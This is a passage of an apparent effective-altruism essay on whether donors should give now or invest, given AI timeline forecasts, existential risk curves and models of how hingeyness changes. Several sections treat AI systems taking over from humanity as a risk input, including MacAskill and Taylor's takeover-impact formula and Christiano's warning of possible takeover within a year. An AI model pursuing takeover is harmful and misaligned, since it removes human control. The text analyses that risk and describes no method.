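where $p$ is the year of the peak and $w$ measures the width. The table compares a wide curve, with $w$ equal to 50 years, with a narrow one, where it is only 10 years.

| Position today | Wide curve, after 3 years | Wide curve, after 10 years | Narrow curve, after 3 years | Narrow curve, after 10 years |
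|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width before the peak | +6% | +20% | +29% | +65% |
| At the peak | −0.2% | −2% | −4% | −39% |
| One width after the peak | −6% | −20% | −29% | −78% |

On the wide curve, risk changes by at most 6% over three years in these cases. The curve is almost flat at its peak, so even someone who believes this is the most dangerous year can have excellent reason to expect next year to be similar. On the narrow curve, the assumption holds over three years only near the peak. Most people who speak of centuries of danger presumably have in mind something like the wide curve or an even wider one.

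The model also suggests another reason why hingeyness can diverge from risk. As society spends more on safety, each further dollar has less to add. Suppose the annual risk is proportional to $S^{-\beta}$, where $S$ is total spending on safety and $\beta$ measures how well it works. An extra dollar lowers the risk by

$$\frac{\beta r}{S}.$$

If technology on balance raises risk by 2% a year while spending on safety grows by 5% a year, the effect of an extra dollar falls by about 8% in three years. Donors who count crowding separately would attribute this decline to crowding, and treat the opportunities themselves as slightly better each year because there is more risk to reduce.

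The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall after the present period of danger. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, he examines the beliefs that existential risk is very high today and that reducing it has astronomical value. These beliefs are in tension in the simple model with constant risk. Thorstad argues that the best way to reconcile them is to suppose that we live in a time of perils, when risk is high but will later fall, and that the fall has to be very large.

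Making the world ten times safer would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would fall far short of securing the future that Parfit described. If annual risk fell from 0.18% to 0.018% after this century, the survivors could expect civilisation to last about another 5,500 years. To expect a million years, they would need an annual risk of one in a million.

Thorstad finds the arguments for such a drop weak. He objected that an earlier version of the growth model, by Aschenbrenner alone, made consumption the source of risk. This may suit climate change, but people who expect a catastrophe usually fear engineered pathogens or AI, where the danger comes from the technology itself, and consuming less does not make a society safe from technology it already has. Thorstad is also unconvinced that greater wisdom or the settlement of space would reduce risk far enough and soon enough. The later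 version makes technology the source of risk, which answers part of the first objection, but it still assumes that society will choose to pay for safety and that the spending will work.

If Thorstad is right and risk stays about where it is, reducing it will be worth about as much next year as this year. Removing a tenth of a year's risk would be worth about a tenth of a year of civilisation whenever a donor did it. That is a great deal of good, but a small fraction of what most longtermists hope to achieve. A donor persuaded by Thorstad could accept the similarity assumption for work on existential risk and still spend the money on something else.

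## Views on which this decade is decisive

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could use only one or the other. They expect such a system to start an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research.

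The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had tried to slow things down. Forecasts like these are exceptions to Hoeijmakers's first premise, that most arguments for a special time concern a century or more.

### From a median to a yearly chance

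AI forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. To compare years, a donor needs to know how likely the event is in each of them. The simplest conversion assumes that the chance is the same every year until the event happens. If the median is $m$ years away, the chance that the event is still to come after $k$ years is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/m}.$$

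Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Halstead also work. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in April he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. If the chance is the same every year, a median 18 months after the end of 2026 implies a 37% chance per year and a 10% chance that there is still no automated coder at the end of 2031.

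In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. If the yearly chance were constant, this would mean about 3% per year and an 86% chance that AGI is still to come in five years. Kokotajlo and the panel are forecasting different events, and neither uses a constant yearly chance, so these figures only illustrate how much the median date can affect the chance that AGI is still to come.

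Lifland and colleagues more recently estimated a 35% to 65% chance that a system better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The table extends both ends of that range at a constant rate, and assumes that hingeyness stays level until the system arrives and then falls to a tenth of that level.

| Forecast | Chance per year | Still to come after 3 years | Still to come after 5 years | Expected fall in hingeyness over 3 years |
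|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 37% | 25% | 10% | 68% |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | 31% | 32% | 15% | 61% |
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | 60% | 6% | 1% | 84% |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | 3% | 92% | 86% | 8% |

If we again call years similar when their hingeyness differs by less than 10%, the similarity assumption holds over three years only for someone whose median date for the event is about 18 or more years away, in 2044 or later. This result depends on how much a donor can still do after the event. If half of the value remained instead of a tenth, hingeyness would still fall by 38% on Kokotajlo's forecast, far more than the 10% threshold.

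Real forecasts give the early years a higher annual chance than later ones, rather than a constant chance. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published Halstead's forecast, which gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That is about 24% per year until 2030 and, if there is no automated coder by then, 13% per year for the next five years. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that when timelines look longer, the uncertainty spreads over more years. One reason is that computing power and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly later. So a donor who shares Halstead's view and reaches 2030 without an automated coder should expect the following years to differ less from one another than the next few do now.

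These forecasts also assume that nothing slows the technology down. In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, because its members thought this more informative than guessing how much governments might intervene. But a donor has to make that guess. If you think the superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, your overall probability for 2027 is 42%.

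### What a gift achieves on each timeline

So far we have assumed that a gift does the same good whenever the event comes. MacAskill and Mia Taylor drop this assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note from January 2026. They compare three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If the timeline is short, one of today's leading American companies will probably build the system, and the world will look much as it does now. Few governments will have prepared, and people who work on AI safety will have more money than they can spend well in the time left. By 2035, AI at today's level or better will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

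MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. The first is to make it less likely that AI systems take over from humanity:

$$\text{takeover impact} = (\text{fall in takeover risk}) \times (\text{value of a future without takeover}).$$

The second is to improve the futures in which AI does not take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup:

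$$\text{trajectory impact} = (\text{rise in the value of those futures}) \times (\text{chance of avoiding takeover}).$$

People who focus on short timelines usually argue that if AI arrives soon, takeover is more likely and fewer people will have worked on preventing it. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points, but both concern only the first factor of takeover impact. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people would then seize control of the world.

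Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second factor by assigning probabilities to four things going right and multiplying them. Each cell lists Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
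| Enough power with people whose values are good enough | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and different value systems can bargain | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

They conclude that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more on the medium timeline than on the short one, and 55–90% more than on the long one. Taylor's last column seems to contain an error, since her four probabilities multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this makes her medium timeline worth about 75% more than her long one, rather than 93% more, and doesn't change the order of the timelines.

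The short timeline is worse mainly because very rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Taylor estimates that if the United States dominates, the risk of a coup there is about 22% on the short timeline, 10% on the medium one and 7% on the long one. The long timeline is worse because China is more likely to gain a decisive lead. She puts the chance of that at 10% on the short timeline, 30% on the medium one and 50% on the long one. If China does gain such a lead, she thinks extreme concentration of power is about as likely as not.

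MacAskill's values are only a fifth to a third of Taylor's, but they roughly agree on the ratios between timelines, which are all a donor needs to choose between them. That agreement is weak evidence, because they discussed the question together and call several of their numbers guesses. They also say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first on another day. The point that both factors matter doesn't depend on their numbers.

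Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should prefer to prepare for 2027 only if they could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points on that timeline. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, because they will be scarce if AI arrives soon. Funders have more reason to prepare for the longer timeline, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a longer timeline gives new organisations and researchers time to develop. Progress would probably also be slower on the longer timeline, so there may be a period in which donors can pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research at a human level and remain under control.

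For work on trajectory impact, they tentatively favour the long timeline because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in that case. They don't know whether people could also do more to improve the future on that timeline. They expect us to understand the problems better by then, but to have less influence over whoever builds the system, especially if the builder is a government or a Chinese company.

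Their term "leverage" differs slightly from hingeyness, which leaves out the gains from investing. One of their reasons for favouring longer timelines is that people can build up more resources first. They report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, which would increase its resources two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But once other donors have more money, an extra dollar may do less. A donor can therefore agree that the movement as a whole would achieve more on a 2035 timeline and still expect a dollar spent directly in 2035 to do less than one spent now.

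### From timelines to calendar years

The year in which AI automates research is not the year in which a donor gives. A gift made in 2027 can help on all three timelines, but a gift made in 2028 comes too late for the first. If $p_s$ is the probability of timeline $s$ and $L_{s,t}$ is the good that a unit of resources does on that timeline when someone spends it in year $t$, then

$$E[h_t] = \sum_s p_s\,L_{s,t}.$$

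MacAskill and Taylor compare the values of $L$ for different $s$. The similarity assumption is about the whole sum for different $t$, so a donor also needs the probabilities and some idea of how soon before the event the spending has to happen.

As an example, give the three timelines probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and use MacAskill's values for the future. Suppose a researcher's work lowers takeover risk twice as much on the short timeline as on either of the others, and a funder's gift lowers it half as much. Both achieve nothing once AI has automated research. In units where removing one point of risk on the short timeline is worth 1, the results are:

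| | Spent in 2027 | Spent in 2028, as forecast today | Spent in 2028, if automation has not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 1.51 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| Funder | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.31 |

As forecast today, the researcher's work will be worth 40% less in 2028 than in 2027, while the funder's gift will be worth only 14% less. If 2027 passes without automation, the researcher's work will be worth 14% less than a year earlier, but the funder's gift will be worth 23% more, because the timeline in which money helps least will have been ruled out. So two people who agree on every probability can reasonably disagree about whether the coming years are alike.

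The drop looks sudden because the example puts the whole short timeline in a single year. If we spread it evenly over 2027 to 2031, hingeyness falls by about 8% in the first year and 24% over three years for the researcher, and by about 3% and 8% for the funder. The funder can then just about keep the similarity assumption over three years, even with a 30% chance that AI research is fully automated within five years.

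Hingeyness could peak before 2035 even if the 2035 timeline has a higher value. If the best preparation for 2035 is to found a research field or train people who will be senior by then, the most valuable time to pay for it may be now. MacAskill and Taylor warn that donors can't always delay such work without some loss. In the formula, $L_{2035,t}$ could be highest in 2027 and lowest in 2034.

### Weighting years by leverage

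A donor may still have influence after an automated researcher arrives. A post on the blog Multiplier starts with the question "timelines to what?" and proposes measuring timelines to the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some of these decisions come before any given milestone and others after it, so they are spread over time and have no single deadline.

The post's probabilities come from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He estimates roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But he thinks only about 15% of the important decisions will come before 2029, and 40% after 2036.

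The post then multiplies these shares by how much a person can achieve in each period, with a factor of 3 before 2029 and one third after 2036. It calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". Counting the first period as 2027 and 2028, we can convert the shares into yearly figures:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Per year | Factor | Share after weighting | Per year |
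|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 7.5% | 3 | 44% | 22% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 6.3% | 1 | 24% | 6% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 5% | 1 | 19% | 5% |
| After 2036 | 40% | – | 1/3 | 13% | – |

Before weighting, the yearly figures decline slowly, although Greenblatt expects AI research to be automated fairly soon. Almost all of the steep fall after 2028 comes from the factor of 3. With a factor of 1.5 instead, the years before 2029 would get 14% each and the next four about 8% each. The factors are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey and, according to the post, may be totally wrong.

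These figures are also shares of decisions, and a gift made in 2027 can influence decisions in 2035. If a gift helps equally with every later decision, one made at the start of 2029 misses only the decisions made in 2027 and 2028. The start of 2029 is then 44% less hingey than the start of 2027 with the weights, and 15% less hingey without them.

The post's example is a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Taking the degree is slightly better than skipping it without the weights, at 63 (1.4 × 45) to 60, but worse with them, at 60 to 87, because she would be in class during the two most valuable years.

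Greenblatt gives more weight to short timelines for two main reasons. If AI arrives later, world leaders and many others will have started to work on the problem, so each person adds less. And if it arrives soon, we already know roughly which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved, so we can aim the work better. MacAskill and Taylor accept a version of both reasons, but neither reason covers their second factor, the value of the future that the work would protect. If we use the factor of 3 for takeover work and also accept MacAskill's estimate that the future is worth 54% more on a 2035 timeline, the advantage of the short timeline falls to about 2.

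Ord, whom the post cites, recommends planning for a distribution of transformation dates instead of a single date. Writing a book or building an organisation might take five years to have much effect. If there is a one-in-five chance of a transformation before then, such a project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. But if the cases where the transformation comes that early count three times as much, the project keeps only 57%, or 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2). People who agree that the dates are very uncertain can therefore still disagree about long projects.

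Work aimed at short timelines may also transfer better to long ones than the reverse. A safety team funded for 2027 can carry on if nothing happens, whereas a research programme designed for 2035 is of little use in 2027. But the techniques, companies and governments that matter in 2035 may be quite different, and the team's skills may be obsolete. A donor who expects the work to transfer well should see a smaller difference between giving now and giving later than the yearly shares suggest, because a gift aimed at the near term also does good in the long term.

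### What a donor could have expected in 2020

When Hoeijmakers assumed in July 2020 that the next few years would be about as hingey as the present, AI forecasts gave him little reason to doubt it. The average forecast on Metaculus, a site that collects people's predictions, put AGI about 50 years away. At a constant rate, this gives a 1.4% chance per year and 4% over three years. If AGI cut hingeyness to a tenth, expected hingeyness would fall by less than 4% over those three years. Davidson's 4% chance of AGI by 2036 would have given an even smaller fall.

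Within about five years, the average AI forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5, raising the implied yearly chance from 1.4% to 13%. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the release of ChatGPT in 2022 did much to shorten people's forecasts. A donor looking at AI forecasts in 2026 would hardly have thought that year resembled 2020.

That doesn't show that Hoeijmakers was wrong, because he made a claim about what to expect. The 2020 forecast, with a median 50 years away, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 13%. Since a person's later forecasts should be expected to average out to their current one, someone with that forecast should have given at most a 26% chance (0.13 ÷ 0.5) to ever thinking AGI by 2030 as likely as not. The change was a surprise, but a careful donor should have thought it quite possible.

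The assumption holds less well over ten years, the horizon of the Founders Pledge report. By the same calculation, even on the forecasts of 2020, expected hingeyness would have fallen by about 12% by 2030, slightly more than our limit allows. The assumption was safer for the donor Hoeijmakers had in mind, who would reconsider after two or three years. That would have been in 2022 or 2023, around the time when opinion began to change.

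It is less clear whether a dollar could do more in 2026 than in 2020. Forecasts that AI is near make work on it more urgent, and people can now study systems that did not exist in 2020. But many more people and much more money now go into the same work. The value of a dollar in 2020 also depends on whether we use the forecasts of that time or those of late 2026. Paying to train safety researchers was a bet on a distant event by the earlier forecasts, but an excellent investment by the later ones, because the researchers would be experienced when they were needed. Under Mogensen's repaired definition, the value of this training counts towards how hingey 2020 was only to the extent that donors at the time would have chosen to fund it.

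### The record of dated forecasts

The strongest reason to distrust any particular year is that the forecasts change quickly. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI took over coding and AI research by 2027. By January 2026 they had pushed back their forecasts to around the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. HotNews.ro quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, as saying that many people had pushed their dates back during the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

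The dates then moved earlier again. After revising his forecast in April 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher, whose abilities go beyond coding, would arrive before 2029. In November he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The group had thought its scenario too fast in January, but by November thought it about right.

Its biggest reason for the latest change was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in the company's own research.

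Hardly anyone had predicted this. From the report, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, under the fastest of their models, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These forecasters underestimated the acceleration, which counts against the view that people close to the field always exaggerate how fast AI is moving.

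The report should not be relied on too heavily, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. It also found that researchers still used the models mostly as assistants.

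Lifland and colleagues published within a week of the report and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their simpler methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These dates span about a year and a half, which matters a great deal when comparing next year with the year after, though little when asking whether a century is special.

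It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast is coming true. The AI Futures Project at one point estimated that the real world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this number came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One respondent cited the leading companies' revenue, which had since overtaken the scenario's. By August the project's estimate was 70–90%, and in November its members judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

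Other dated predictions can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and complained that the prediction was too vague and had no intermediate steps that people could check along the way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set the company an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said it might completely fail to reach it.

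Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later, while Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier. People have often overrated the importance of their own time, so a donor has reason to take forecasts of later dates seriously.

If a donor gives equal weight to Kokotajlo's forecast from April and the expert panel's, treating them for simplicity as forecasts of the same event, then under the same assumptions as before, expected hingeyness falls by 38% over three years. The fall is 68% under Kokotajlo's forecast alone and 8% under the panel's. Uncertainty about the date therefore makes the expected fall smaller than Kokotajlo's forecast implies, but doesn't eliminate it. Even a donor who gives Kokotajlo only a 10% weight should expect a fall of 14%. The expected fall is below 10% only if that weight is under about 4%, which seems hard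 to justify after a year in which well-informed sceptics underestimated how fast AI was speeding up research.

### The value of an extra year

Some people in AI now treat single years as decisive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, during METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He asked for "an extra year or two". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went further in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that he predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

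Warnings of this kind are only partly independent evidence about dates. Christiano and the AI Futures Project revised their views after the METR report, so a donor who treats them as separate confirmations of 2027 counts much of the same evidence twice. Amodei has access to data that outsiders lack, but he runs a company that was preparing to go public. His call for a slowdown could make that company lose its lead, so it is harder to dismiss as advertising, but it isn't evidence about whether the important year is 2027 or 2029.

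An extra year is valuable only if people can finish something useful in it. Suppose a safety method needs three more years of work and the dangerous system will arrive in 18 months. A one-year delay leaves the method six months short, while a two-year delay allows it to be finished with six months to spare. In this case the second year is worth far more than the first, and a donor who can help secure only one year achieves nothing unless others secure the rest.

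Hingeyness also depends on how people respond to the expected arrival of advanced AI. Money that makes a slowdown more likely does the most good while companies and governments are still deciding whether to slow down. By December 2026 Amodei had published a second essay, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes as setting out five things that AI legislation should contain. If lawmakers take up such proposals, a donor who wants to influence the text may have only months to do so, regardless of when the systems arrive. The Indian Express names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of a slowdown, and President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among its opponents, so a donor can't count on a slowdown.

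Mowshowitz advises against any plan that assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. If companies or governments slow down, the chance of a decisive event will be spread over more years and will vary less from year to year. A donor who now sees a 40% chance that a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 might then see a 10% chance in each of the following four years.

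## What the assumption does in the choice between giving now and investing

A donor who invests for a year does more good than one who gives at once if the money grows faster than the good done by each dollar shrinks. How accurate the similarity assumption has to be therefore depends on how fast the money grows. Hoeijmakers expected shares to return about 5% a year after inflation. He thought a committed donor's values had a 2% chance of drifting each year, on top of the 0.2% yearly chance of losing the money altogether. If we treat the money as wasted in both of those cases, a dollar kept for a year becomes

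$$1.05 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 1.027$$

usable dollars on average. If hingeyness stays the same, waiting gains 2.7%. If hingeyness falls by more than 2.6% a year, waiting loses.

### How similar is similar enough

Earlier we called two years similar when their hingeyness differed by less than 10%. A fall of 2.6% a year adds up to only 7.7% over three years, so two dates three years apart can count as similar even though a donor should clearly prefer the earlier one.

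The threshold depends a lot on the other estimates. Hoeijmakers thought a skilled investor could earn 7%. A professional investor replied that 5% was already too high, because interest rates on safe assets had fallen by about three percentage points, and that 2% was a better starting point. Another reader thought 1% was a realistic yearly risk of loss, since many disasters short of extinction could also wipe out savings. The 2% for value drift applies to someone who has limited their own future choices, for example with a donor-advised fund and a committee of trustees. For ordinary members of the effective altruism community, Hoeijmakers's sources suggested about 10%.

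| Assumptions | Usable value after a year | Yearly change in hingeyness at which waiting and giving tie | The same over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% return, 2% drift, 0.2% loss | +2.7% | −2.6% | −7.7% |
| 7% return | +4.7% | −4.4% | −12.7% |
| 2% return | −0.2% | +0.2% | +0.7% |
| 1% loss | +1.9% | −1.8% | −5.4% |
| 10% drift | −5.7% | +6.0% | +19% |

Each row after the first changes one number. In two of them, a donor should give now even if the coming years are as hingey as this one. For someone who earns 5% on shares but has made no binding commitment, waiting makes sense only if hingeyness *rises* by 6% a year.

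The slopes calculated earlier are often close to these thresholds. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's median AGI date of 2050 implied a fall of about 8% over three years, which almost exactly cancels the gain in the top row. So a donor who expects AGI a generation from now and regards the next few years as much like this one can still have no reason to wait apart from learning.

### Learning and other donors' money

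Learning makes waiting more attractive and crowding makes it less so. If learning raises the value of a gift by a fraction $L$ each year, funding from like-minded donors grows by a fraction $F$, and returns are logarithmic, then a year's wait multiplies the good done by

$$1.027 \times \frac{1+L}{1+F} \times \frac{h_{t+1}}{h_t}.$$

Hingeyness here has Hoeijmakers's narrow meaning.

In the earlier example, where the chance of choosing the right project rose from 60% to 80% in three years, learning added about 10% a year. With no crowding, waiting would then be better unless hingeyness fell by more than 11.5% a year. If other donors' money grows by 9% a year, that limit is again 3.5%. If it grows by 37% a year, as the funding available to effective altruism did from 2015 to 2021, hingeyness has to rise by 21% a year to justify waiting. Even learning fast enough to make gifts ten times as effective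 in ten years would not quite offset crowding at that rate.

Hoeijmakers assumed far less crowding. After readers objected, he doubled his allowance for it in the cautious case, from 2% to 4% a year, and revised his estimate of the risk of loss. In his updated model, which included learning, investing for one year gave a donor about 1.01 times the impact of giving now.

That leaves a margin of 1%. If hingeyness falls by more than 1% a year, the average gain from the first year's wait disappears. None of the reasons he gave for expecting the next few years to be similarly hingey could show that the fall will be smaller than that. He also appealed to the option value of waiting, but with a margin this small, most of the case for waiting the first year has to depend on it.

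### From 1.01 after one year to more than 10 after ten

The same model gave an average multiplier far above 10 after ten years. Growth of 1% a year for a decade comes to only 10.5%, so steady growth can't explain the result.

The explanation is uncertainty about the yearly rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that waiting loses 5.6% of a gift's impact each year and a 10% chance that it gains 60%. The average after one year is

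$$0.9 \times 0.944 + 0.1 \times 1.6 = 1.01.$$

Money given after ten years does 0.56 times as much good as money given at the start in the losing case, and 110 times as much in the winning case. Waiting ten years therefore multiplies the donor's expected impact by 11.5, although in nine cases out of ten they would have done nearly twice as much good by giving at the start.

This happens only if the same rate persists from year to year. If each year's rate were drawn independently from the same two possibilities, the ten-year average would be 1.01 to the tenth power, or 1.105. Some of Hoeijmakers's rates probably do persist, since a badly designed fund is likely to stay badly designed. But learning seems unlikely to add 60% every year for a decade, because the easiest discoveries usually come first.

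The ten-year figure is also unstable because it depends on a handful of extreme samples. Hoeijmakers noted that the software drew only 5,000 samples, and that rerunning the model gave averages anywhere between 13 and 13,000.

One commenter pointed out that in those draws, which gave the model's best outcomes, the community's money grew enormously while each extra dollar stayed as useful as before. This could happen because the model sampled investment returns and diminishing returns independently, but in reality the two go together. If every like-minded donor's wealth grows tenfold and returns to giving are logarithmic, one donor has ten times as much to give but each dollar does a tenth as much good, so the gain from investing is exactly zero.

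### The Founders Pledge study

The project's final report used a simpler model. Founders Pledge imagined a member called Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as possible. She can give the money now or have a fund give it in ten years. The model multiplies three factors: the financial returns, how much the fund will still support high-impact work, and how cost-effective the best opportunities it can find will be then, relative to now.

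On average, Mary does nine times as much good by investing as by giving now. Investing has a 70% chance of doing more good, and the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.1 to nearly 40.

This model has no separate factor for hingeyness. Its third factor combines changes in the opportunities, learning, and other donors' spending, and the estimates for it drew on the expert survey. So the study doesn't need the similarity assumption as a separate premise, only the weaker claim that learning will outweigh whatever makes giving less effective. Most of the experts thought this highly likely, but Founders Pledge thought it somewhat plausible that new funders would outweigh learning.

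Most of the ninefold gain must come from this third factor. On Hoeijmakers's figures, returns, drift and loss together multiply the money by 1.3 over ten years, leaving a factor of about seven for the third. The study's other results also suggest this, because the expected ratio varies by cause while investment returns do not. The ratio was only 2.1 for helping people alive today, with a 50% chance that investing is better, and 4.2 for reducing animal suffering, with a 60% chance. Founders Pledge attributes the lower ratio for people alive today mostly to slower learning, since development economists have studied the problem for decades.

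How far hingeyness would have to fall before Mary should give now depends on whether she goes by the median or the average. A lognormal curve with the same 90% interval, the usual shape for a product of uncertain factors, has a median of 2 and an average of about 10, which roughly matches the study's results. If hingeyness fell by a further half over the ten years, investing would be as likely to do worse than giving now as to do better, but the average ratio would still be about 4.5. Hingeyness would have to fall by almost 90%, or about 20% a year, to bring the average down to 1.

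The threshold is 2.6% a year for a donor who counts only money and about 20% for one who accepts the study's average. The difference comes from the small chance that learning brings enormous gains, so small changes in hingeyness matter more to a donor who doubts that chance.

The case for investing is also weaker if fast learning and falling hingeyness have the same cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that ten years of learning makes a gift 20 times as effective, and that otherwise it adds nothing. On average, the gift becomes 8.6 times as effective. If hingeyness also falls to a tenth of its present level in an unrelated 40% of cases, the average is still 5.5 times. But if the learning comes from AI systems that do research, and the same systems settle most of what a donor hoped to influence, the two changes happen together and the average drops to 1.4 times. An estimate that combines the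 experts' views on learning with a separate forecast of AI would leave out this connection.

Mary's choice also leaves out what Founders Pledge calls investment-like giving, which means spending now to produce more money or people for later use, such as by persuading others to invest to give. Founders Pledge thinks this can match or beat the stock market, partly because the people it recruits will also benefit from later learning. A donor who finds such an opportunity can give today without any view about whether the coming years are more or less hingey.

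### How much of a fund to spend each year

So far the donor has either given everything now or invested everything. That is right for a donor whose gifts are too small to use up any opportunity. A large donor faces diminishing returns within each year, and should usually give some money now and invest the rest.

Trammell's formula makes this precise. Assume that the good done in a year is $h_t \ln x_t$, where $x_t$ is the donor's spending, that hingeyness changes by a fraction $g$ each year, and that the fund survives each year with probability $\beta$. The donor should then spend

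$$1-\beta(1+g)$$

of the fund every year. With Hoeijmakers's figures for drift and loss, $\beta$ is 0.978. If hingeyness is flat, the donor spends 2.2% a year. If it falls by 2.6% a year, the share is 4.7%, and if it falls by 10% a year, 12%. There is no cliff edge at which the verdict reverses, so a large donor can afford to be slightly wrong about the similarity assumption.

The investment return doesn't appear in the formula. With logarithmic returns to spending, a richer future donor has more to spend but gets less from each dollar, and the two effects cancel. High investment returns are a reason to wait if returns to spending diminish more slowly than this, and a reason to spend more now if they diminish faster.

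Trammell's own work also includes less patient funders. In the simplest case, where opportunities stay the same, patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient funders spend nothing later. Because the impatient funders pay for the early years, a patient donor does better by saving for the years they neglect. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the years are similar, since a later funding gap has to be as worth filling as one today. If most of the good has to happen before a deadline, patience gives a donor no reason to leave the early years to others.

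Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer assumed such a deadline in their 2022 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which treats all funders of AI safety as a single funder. Spending builds up stocks of research and of influence, and the outcome depends on how large those stocks are when AGI arrives. The arrival date is uncertain, and both stocks can lose value in the meantime. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with actual spending of at most 3%.

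The simple formula gives a similar range if we assume that money is useless once AGI arrives. The expert panel's forecast gives a 3% yearly chance of arrival, which implies spending 5% a year. If we treat the arrival of an automated coder as the deadline instead, Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast gives a 37% yearly chance, which implies spending 38%. These results depend almost entirely on the assumption that money becomes useless at that point, which MacAskill came to dispute.

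### Saving for the intelligence explosion

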